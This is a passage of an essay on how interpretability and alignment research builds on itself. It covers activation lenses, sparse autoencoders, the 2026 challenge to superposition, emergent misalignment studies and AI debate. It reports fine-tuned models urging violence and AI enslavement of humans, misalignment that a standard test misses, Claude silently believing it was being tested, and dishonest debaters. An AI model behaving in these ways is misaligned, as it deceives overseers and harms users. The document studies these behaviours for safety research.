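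Readers disagreed about the neuroscience, and some doubted the lens itself. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant whether or not the comparison with the brain holds. But *J-Lens*, a post on an attempted replication with GPT-2, found the new lens worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The replication averaged over only 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original, though using 150 changed little. GPT-2 is also very small, so the result may just mean that the lens needs a larger model.

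The lens had a more specific problem on large models. In early layers it often returned junk, such as fragments of words and strings of asterisks. Either those layers contained nothing that words could express, or errors were building up as the calculation passed backward through many layers. *R-lens* tested the second explanation by changing only how the slopes are calculated, with three rules:

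- It treats the factor that rescales the stream as a constant.
- It treats the nonlinear part of each neuron's function as a constant multiplier.
- Where a neuron multiplies two signals, it splits the credit between them.

If a neuron multiplies two signals, 2 and 3, its output is 6. Multiplying each signal by its slope gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, so together they receive credit for 12. Under the last rule, the R-lens gives each signal 3 instead, for a total of 6.

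Given the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not find it until layer 14. Across a set of such prompts, the R-lens had the hidden concept among its top ten words more often than the J-lens did. This advantage was absent in the smallest models, grew with model size, and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

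To test whether the models use these directions, which readable words alone wouldn't show, the researchers removed the direction for the hidden concept while each model answered 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens's directions than when they removed the J-lens's. This is good evidence that the early layers contained usable concepts that the J-lens had missed.

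In October, Anthropic presented another version, the J++ lens, from a fellowship project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It is designed to handle noisy texts, which can distort the average. In the Mars example, a fourth text with a slope of −2.4 would bring the average down to zero, and "Mars" would disappear from the list. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The lens also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out junk words. In Anthropic's own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

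The result is still one table per layer, so anyone who uses the J-lens can swap in the new version without changing anything else. The R-lens researchers released their lenses, and Ayonrinde's project released its code, lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Within about three months, the second lens had corrected a fault in the first, and the third included that correction and another.

### What the new methods owe to autoencoders

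None of the three lenses requires an SAE. The J-lens needs the model's weights, slopes that any machine learning software can compute, and the idea of the residual stream from the 2021 transformer framework, so someone could have built it without the SAE papers.

The R-lens takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an explainable AI technique related to the saliency maps Olah had distanced the field from. *RelP* (2025) had brought the technique into circuit research, where it made a fast approximation of activation patching less noisy. In this case, the field did use older work from another community.

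Researchers use the J-lens, as they use SAEs, to describe part of an activation as a sum of a few directions. An SAE's directions come without labels, but the J-lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the token serves as the label. So the lens can't easily show a concept that no single token expresses.

The SAE years contributed more clearly to the lenses through people and institutions. Lindsey worked on crosscoders and attribution graphs before the lenses, and Ayonrinde had published on SAE design. The fellowship programme and Neuronpedia had both supported work on the earlier methods. The lenses depend only weakly on SAEs if the test is whether later researchers would have had to do the earlier work themselves. But a field can keep its people and habits of sharing after it drops a method, and these probably explain partly why the lenses improved so quickly.

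Another of Anthropic's new methods draws more on SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. One copy of the language model describes the activation, a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description, and the researchers train the two together to reduce the reconstruction error. Kantamneni had led one of the three tests on which SAEs did badly.

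The training objective is again reconstruction error, but the researchers also tested the method on a safety task from the beginning. In an automated exercise, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new autoencoder did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. Access to such data had made the earlier hidden-goal exercise easier. The method also helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. One weakness that SAEs don't share is that a language model writes the descriptions, which can include invented details that aren't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

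Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool in June 2026. The practical tests had lowered expectations of what SAEs could do, but they hadn't challenged the older premise that models store features in superposition. Nick Cammarata, one of the *Distill* researchers, rejected that premise in work that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*.

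## The 2026 challenge to superposition

Another insider had questioned the field's foundations before Cammarata. In 2025 Lee Sharkey, who had co-written Conjecture's early report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), gave a talk at Google DeepMind and published it as *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He used Kuhn's account of science to argue that interpretability had taken its basic concepts from neuroscience, and that the research built on them was now in crisis.

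### What the field inherited

Olah and colleagues had said that interpretability lacked a shared framework. Sharkey thinks it always had one, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind with simple neural networks. Researchers in these fields already assumed that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap. The methods are similar too. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what neurons in a cat's visual cortex do by finding what excited them, much as interpretability researchers collect the texts that activate a feature. Interpretability researchers also set activations to zero to see what stops working, as neuroscientists do when they cool or burn part of a brain.

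Some people worked in both fields. Trenton Bricken, who led Anthropic's first SAE paper, also wrote a Harvard thesis titled *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025).

Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain some interpretable structure, until polysemantic neurons hindered their progress. Neuroscientists had known of a similar phenomenon, mixed selectivity, perhaps since 1998. The two aren't quite the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that mixed selectivity concerns combinations of task variables, and warns against treating all neurons with several responses as examples of one phenomenon. The second wave began with the toy models of 2022 and relied on sparse dictionaries. In Sharkey's view, it entered a crisis in 2025, and DeepMind's negative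 results were the final trigger.

Sharkey lists the problems that the second wave had left unsolved:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features take up several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to find them or tell where one ends.
- The theory doesn't explain why features form particular geometric patterns.
- Small dictionaries miss features, but the entries in large ones aren't indivisible units either.
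- Features split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads, and the partial solutions don't fit together.
- Attempts to use dictionaries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

Sharkey admits that this history is subjective, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could still call it pre-paradigmatic. Other researchers had already documented most of the problems on the list, so it is harder to dismiss. These are problems with describing a network by its activations, and none of them shows that superposition is false. Sharkey's alternative describes the network by its weights.

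### Splitting the weights

The alternative, parameter decomposition, starts from the idea that a network uses only part of what it has learned on any one input. If part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part shouldn't change the answer to a question about tax law. Researchers therefore try to write the weights as a sum of components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. Sharkey calls these components the network's mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

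The earliest version cost too much and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) continued the work on transformers. Then Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights as

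W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where V_c determines what piece c reads from the input, U_c determines what it writes, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on a given input, as a number g_c from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number anywhere between g_c and 1, and train the decomposition so that the model's output barely changes. A necessary piece stays on, but an unnecessary one must be harmless whether it is on, off or somewhere in between. Some of these combinations are random, and others are the most damaging that an optimiser can find.

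This requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose a weight doubles its input, and a decomposition replaces it with one piece that doubles the input for cats and another that doubles it for dogs, plus a Δ of −2 so that the total is still 2. On a picture of a cat, only the cat piece counts as necessary, and the output is correct with the others off. But switching on the dog piece, which is supposed to have no effect here, raises the output to four times the input. Training therefore penalises the split.

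The method seems to work. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to it from half to four times the usual number, and it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given. The pieces could also span several attention heads. For example, one pair made the model attend to the previous few tokens, a behaviour spread across heads. In a further test, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

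The decomposition is far from complete, though. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. An optimiser searching for a damaging combination of pieces did moderate harm when given 20 steps, but wrecked the output when given 160. The method beat transcoders at a given sparsity when each used its standard training objective, but not consistently when both used the same one. One of the researchers also acknowledged in the discussion of *Interpreting language model parameters* that the method may struggle to separate circuits that are active on every token.

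Computing power is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of it, and propose recovering only the components that matter for chosen inputs. Researchers have also rarely compared parameter decomposition with other methods on practical tasks. When *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* described removing a model's German while keeping its other languages, a reader asked whether an SAE would have done as well.

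Parameter decomposition allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues let the method use more pieces than a weight table has rows or columns, so that it can find mechanisms that work on overlapping features. Another researcher at the same company, Goodfire, went further.

### The car circuit and the V-shaped neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay which he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence that had persuaded them that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In his view, a neuron's meanings are usually related, and researchers can study neurons directly without first training a dictionary to separate those meanings.

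Cammarata starts with the circuit that he and Olah used to introduce superposition in 2020, in which InceptionV1's car detector feeds into neurons that mostly detect dogs. They thought the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons to save space. If so, something later in the network should use that combination of neurons to recover the car. Cammarata now says that nothing does, and that the connections are a case of ordinary generalisation. He and Olah published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none from anyone else. A large research programme had taken its central idea from an example that nobody had replicated, even though InceptionV1 was public and *Distill* had invited outsiders to help.

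Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he thinks detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires for the nose of a bullet train too, and that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

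The dobermann and the pool table are good evidence because nobody would have predicted them from the description "cats and cars". It is less obvious how a V shape explains the cat legs that the 2020 article also listed.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed to help deep networks learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, which has the same size and training data, he counts 99 to 100 percent as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated things, those neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

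The size experiment is probably the essay's best evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, since it could have produced the opposite result. But a clean retrained network doesn't prove that the original was clean. For evidence about the original, Cammarata relies on a retrained copy of its design, in which he followed the least legible neurons and found them spreading into neighbouring concepts.

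He calls this pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated. A neuron in a frontier model seemed to respond to "pr", strings of encoded characters and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they were also "pr" words.

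### Ninety percent of neuron poles

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is one side of a neuron. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation never falls far below zero. Many newer models use gated neurons, which compute

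a = σ(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the input, and σ turns most negative values into something close to zero. With the usual choice of σ, g = 2 and u = 3 give an activation of about 5.3, while g = 2 and u = −3 give about −5.3. In one case the neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream, and in the other it subtracts it. Very different texts can produce the two results, so researchers count them as separate units. A neuron that went strongly positive for French and strongly negative for baseball would have two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles would have one.

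Commentators often compare the 90 percent with a much lower figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The models differ, and the 2023 figure counts neurons while the new one counts poles. The tests also differ. In 2023, one language model had to describe a neuron well enough for another to predict its activations, so a neuron could fail because the description was bad. The new audit tests whether a neuron has one main job, and a neuron can pass even if that job doesn't predict its weaker activations.

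Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. This helps to separate the causes. The model hadn't changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools and a different standard. Newer models and the switch to poles can account only for the rest of the increase. The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The result depends more on how readily Cammarata and the tools classified a neuron as having one main meaning.

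### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as a single thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. He doesn't think this matters much, and says he kept the number only because early readers felt lost without one. He cares about why things share a neuron. If they are related, researchers can use the relation to understand the neuron, whereas they would learn almost nothing from an arbitrary mixture.

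This is a reasonable reply, but the disagreement then becomes about what counts as "related". Someone who looks long enough can find a connection between most things. An explanation is convincing when it predicts new cases, as the V shape did, and a percentage can't show how many of the others would do the same.

Weak activations are the hardest part. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata says that including weak activations usually adds related things and seldom makes a neuron meaningless. He also attributes some neurons' apparent extra functions to the tools used to study them. One tool analyzed the *Titanic* neuron using only the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

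Nanda also objects that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they have the whole picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, so it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for "deception". He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. Compounding is a reason to expect the work to get easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will be complete.

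Others were blunter. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Outside the field, the reception was much warmer. Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, explored what would follow if Cammarata were right, but warned that he may well not be. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that people at OpenAI outside interpretability were treating the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers were calling it "fine". Those researchers included Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders.

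### Tests by other researchers

When the essay appeared, Cammarata had not yet published the promised companion paper with the technical details. Two papers from outside Goodfire are relevant to the claim about language models.

In January, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and two colleagues had already revisited a 2024 comparison by Marks and colleagues, who had needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for a model's performance on subject–verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that such comparisons should have used the neurons' activations themselves rather than the MLP layer's output, which mixes them together. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring each neuron's influence as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. But each neuron in a small circuit can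 still do several things, so this is better evidence for studying neurons directly than for the claim that each has one job.

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski came closer to testing that claim in October, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They split neurons by sign, as Cammarata does, and checked whether an automated judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. Cammarata therefore seems to be right about strong activations, though the critics have a point about weak ones.

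Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models they studied, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. The other features were less reliable. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, each with about a million entries, only 22,000 features appeared in both, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

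Transcoders still have some advantages. In a sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In one example, three neurons that each did several things were active for the colour red, and the transcoder combined neurons into a feature for red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity, but they aren't sure to what extent the model itself represents the extra features that transcoders find.

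### What depends on superposition

Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, and a neuron with several meanings is not the same as superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how each can occur without the other. For example, a layer with two neurons could store two features as perpendicular directions, each diagonal to the neuron axes. Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition because the layer would have no more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to neurons having several meanings in a trained model.

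The reverse is also possible. Neurons can pass on their results only through the residual stream, and in a deep model they far outnumber its dimensions. If nearly every neuron computes something different, the stream has to carry many more signals than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Clean neurons therefore make superposition in the stream more likely, unless most of them write variations on the same few signals. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* makes the same distinction between neurons that do several things and a stream that carries more signals than it has dimensions.

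Researchers still disagree about superposition itself. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues see ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, but Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests the hypothesis with features from real text. A layer with 1,024 ordinary neurons learned to imitate one with 8,192 sparsely active neurons quite closely. This shows that a narrow layer can approximate a much wider one, as superposition requires. But the narrow layer was trained only to imitate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models learn the same arrangement.

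If superposition turned out to be rare in real networks, the toy-model results would still hold for toy models but would no longer explain why real neurons are hard to read. Conjecture's tentative estimate of how many features a small model stores would lose its meaning, as would the plan to make models safer by listing every overlapping feature. There would be much less reason to train a dictionary before looking at neurons, or to pursue projects such as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which trains sparse models because ordinary ones seem too tangled.

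Much of the work with SAEs and transcoders assumes only that a short list of directions can usefully describe what a model is doing, whether or not the model stores more features than it has dimensions. The best example is the intermediate step "Texas" that models take to get from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic found it in Claude with cross-layer transcoders, Hanna and colleagues found it in Gemma with different transcoders, and Arora and colleagues found such a step in Llama with plain neurons, which they could change to alter the answer. Because the finding holds across different units, it can't depend much on the theory behind any one of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same with arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. The transcoder features that mattered most for addition matched neurons that other researchers had already identified, and removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from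 94 to 31 percent.

The improvements to SAE designs still make descriptions more accurate at a given sparsity, but this matters less if the neurons already provide a good description. This objection applies less to SAEs trained on the residual stream, because the stream has no neurons to read instead.

Other parts of this line of research never depended on superposition or sparse dictionaries. Activation patching copies activations from one run to another, regardless of what they represent. The algebra of the residual stream and the account of induction heads predate the toy models. TransformerLens and nnsight work with any activation. Attribution graphs can be built from neurons as well as learned features, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) develops a way to measure what neurons respond to without arguing that either unit is better.

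The critics used these shared resources too. Arora and colleagues built on Marks's code and test data and took their SAEs from Llama Scope. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders, and Piotrowski had helped write circuit-tracer.

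## Which conditions mattered, and which other alignment agendas have them

People who doubted superposition could test it with the same models, code and data as people who believed in it. Much alignment research has had far less in common to work with. Eight features of the interpretability work might explain why it accumulated:

- Anyone could download models and study them.
- Experiments were cheap and quick.
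- Each result had a definite defect that someone else could try to repair.
- Groups shared a measure of success.
- They could reuse one another's code, data and trained dictionaries.
- At least one group kept publishing on the subject.
- Newcomers had a way in.
- The work brought money and prestige.

Some of these conditions may be effects of early success rather than causes. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was already building on itself by October 2023, when researchers had small open models, cheap training runs and the toy-model paper's suggestions to try. An agreed measure and a full set of dictionaries for a large model came only in 2024, so they can't have started the process, though they probably sped it up. It's harder to tell whether money was a cause or an effect, because Anthropic paid interpretability researchers from the beginning, but a lot of outside interest followed the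 SAE papers. Training for newcomers helped the field grow and also expanded as it grew.

Open models and easy experiments can't be the whole explanation either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, which makes experiments unusually easy to design and repeat. But that is true of deep learning in general, and not every line of research on neural networks builds on itself.

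Comparing mechanistic interpretability with other agendas is a better test of which conditions mattered. Research on emergent misalignment began with a surprising experiment, while research on debate began with a theoretical proposal, so the two started under different conditions.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and said that AI should enslave humans. A copy trained on secure code didn't do this. Even for this first experiment, Betley's team adapted its training data from a 2024 project on deceptive models.

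The paper also supplied a way to measure misalignment. Betley's team asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was meant to exclude gibberish. Most later studies kept this procedure. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) copies the judge's instructions word for word from another group's paper.

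Outsiders could join in cheaply. The post *emergent misalignment on a budget*, whose authors gave Harvard College email addresses, reproduced the effect in an open model with 32 billion parameters by training an add-on to a single layer. The add-on, called a LoRA, leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction. In its smallest form, the new weights are

W′ = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers. If W is a table of 5,000 by 5,000, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. (The students used somewhat larger corrections.) The effect was strong in two of the four layers they tried and essentially absent in one.

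The original effect was weak in most smaller open models. Edward Turner and colleagues fixed this with new training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), one of their models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time, and they studied models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

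Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know what changes inside the model. They ran GPT-4o on 44 of Betley's prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and passed the activations through an SAE with 2.1 million features. For each feature they computed

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and ended up with ten. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. They argue that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones because those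 characters would give such answers.

This is a better result for SAEs than most of the practical tests of 2025. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. But Wang and colleagues also call this a fairly easy case, because they knew what behaviour to look for and could reproduce it at will. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones can realign the model.

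Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Bonn then repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Their study is an especially clear example of reuse. They took their method from OpenAI, their questions from Betley's team and their training data from James Chua and colleagues. They used Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the Gemma models and Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen's for Llama and Qwen, and looked up descriptions of the features on Neuronpedia.

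Vetter and colleagues found similar features, including ones for jailbreaks and sarcasm. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they picked by hand caused any misalignment, but features picked at random almost never did. They also searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features. Fine-tuning on that text didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from it did. So villains in the training text may be part of the cause, but the form of the fine-tuning data also matters.

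### Corrections to emergent misalignment

By 2026, much of the work was finding faults in earlier results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result but found a consistent effect from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. This shows that the original method works on fewer models than many readers had assumed, though it doesn't refute Turner's results on small models, which came from different training data and a different test. The paper also found that the misalignment usually appears late in training, and that stopping early avoided it while keeping 93 percent of the coding skill on average.

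They also criticise the eight questions, which Betley's team had chosen because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. With only eight questions, a single one can change the score a lot. A model that gives misaligned answers to one question 80 percent of the time, and never to the other seven, scores 10 percent, and replacing that question may reduce the score to zero.

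Another correction concerns how easily misalignment can be undone. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples each, removed nearly all the misalignment they could measure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found a similar effect with financial advice. Training on 40 good examples realigned a misaligned model, and more bad advice no longer corrupted it. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared and they could corrupt the model again. Wang and colleagues used different data, so their result doesn't necessarily have the same flaw.

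A more serious problem is that such repairs can leave misalignment that the usual test doesn't detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when asked to format its answers as a Python string, as if it were completing code, it gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour had the same weakness. The usual test missed it because its questions don't look like code.

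Betley was correcting his own earlier work. The original paper had found no emergent misalignment with a version of the data in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by adding similar cues to the test questions.

Researchers have made much less progress on explaining the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the activations of the original model, using

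distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data produced less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look stronger, though the pattern held in many layers. Distance made no difference when a model was merely told to act evil. Directions for misalignment also didn't always carry over between models. The direction from a model trained on insecure code was nearly unrelated to the one from a model trained on medical advice, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

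Li and colleagues' evidence counts strongly against a single evil direction that every misaligned model shares. It counts less against explanations based on characters in general, because fine-tuning could teach a model to adopt a character mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this with their term "conditional personas".

The question is hard to settle because each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and training settings. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have kept adding new ways to cause the effect but have hardly changed how they measure it. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They leave out items from the same domain as the fine-tuning data and compare nearly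 every harmful dataset with a harmless one that uses the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with the same score on Betley's questions could misbehave in quite different ways.

Emergent misalignment therefore shows all four signs of accumulation in under two years. It also had nearly all eight conditions from the start, some of them inherited from interpretability, so we can't tell from this case which ones mattered. A shared measure arrived very early, which let people compare results at once, but for over a year many of them used eight questions that had been picked for being interesting.

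### Debate as a computational idea

Debate had a much slower start. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for them to check. They proposed training two systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

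The argument for this came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a board game lasts ten more moves, with ten options at each move. To check by brute force whether the first player can guarantee a win, a judge would have to consider ten billion sequences of moves. In a debate, one system plays the moves it says will win and the other plays the best replies it can find. The judge then only has to look at the end of one sequence. In the idealised version, a judge with limited time and two perfect debaters can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes many games of this sort. Without debaters, the judge can only check answers that come with a short proof, which corresponds to the class NP.

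Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents took turns revealing pixels to support different digits. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Human judges reading arguments might do much worse, because arguments can include false claims, whereas these agents could only reveal real pixels.

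People could state the theory's defect precisely. In the board game, the judge does little work, but the honest debater has to know the best move, which may mean searching all ten billion sequences. Ten more moves would multiply that work by another ten billion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules under which the honest debater's work grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater does exponentially more. These rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original rules didn't.

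Experiments with people revealed another defect, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks the claim down and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest side can then win without doing far more work than its opponent, but only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

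*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites all these stages, from the 2018 proposal to the 2025 remedy, and continues the same mathematical work. This work accumulated with hardly any open-weight models, shared code or experiments. It needed a definite defect and a way to tell whether someone had fixed it, here a proof. But the same few people wrote most of the main papers, so there is less evidence that outsiders used the work. An early exception is *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models the 2018 proposal as a game and lists several related projects.

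### Debate with people and language models

The experiments took longer because they needed debaters who could argue in ordinary language. A group at New York University used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters have read the story and can quote from it, but the judge doesn't get to read all of it. This imitates an expert who knows more than the supervisor, and the researchers still know the right answer. In the group's first results, from 2022, reading one or two rounds of human-written arguments didn't help people choose the right answer.

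Julian Michael and colleagues, from the same group, tried again in 2023 with longer, interactive debates between people. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. The comparison matters because a single adviser could also help judges just by supplying quotations.

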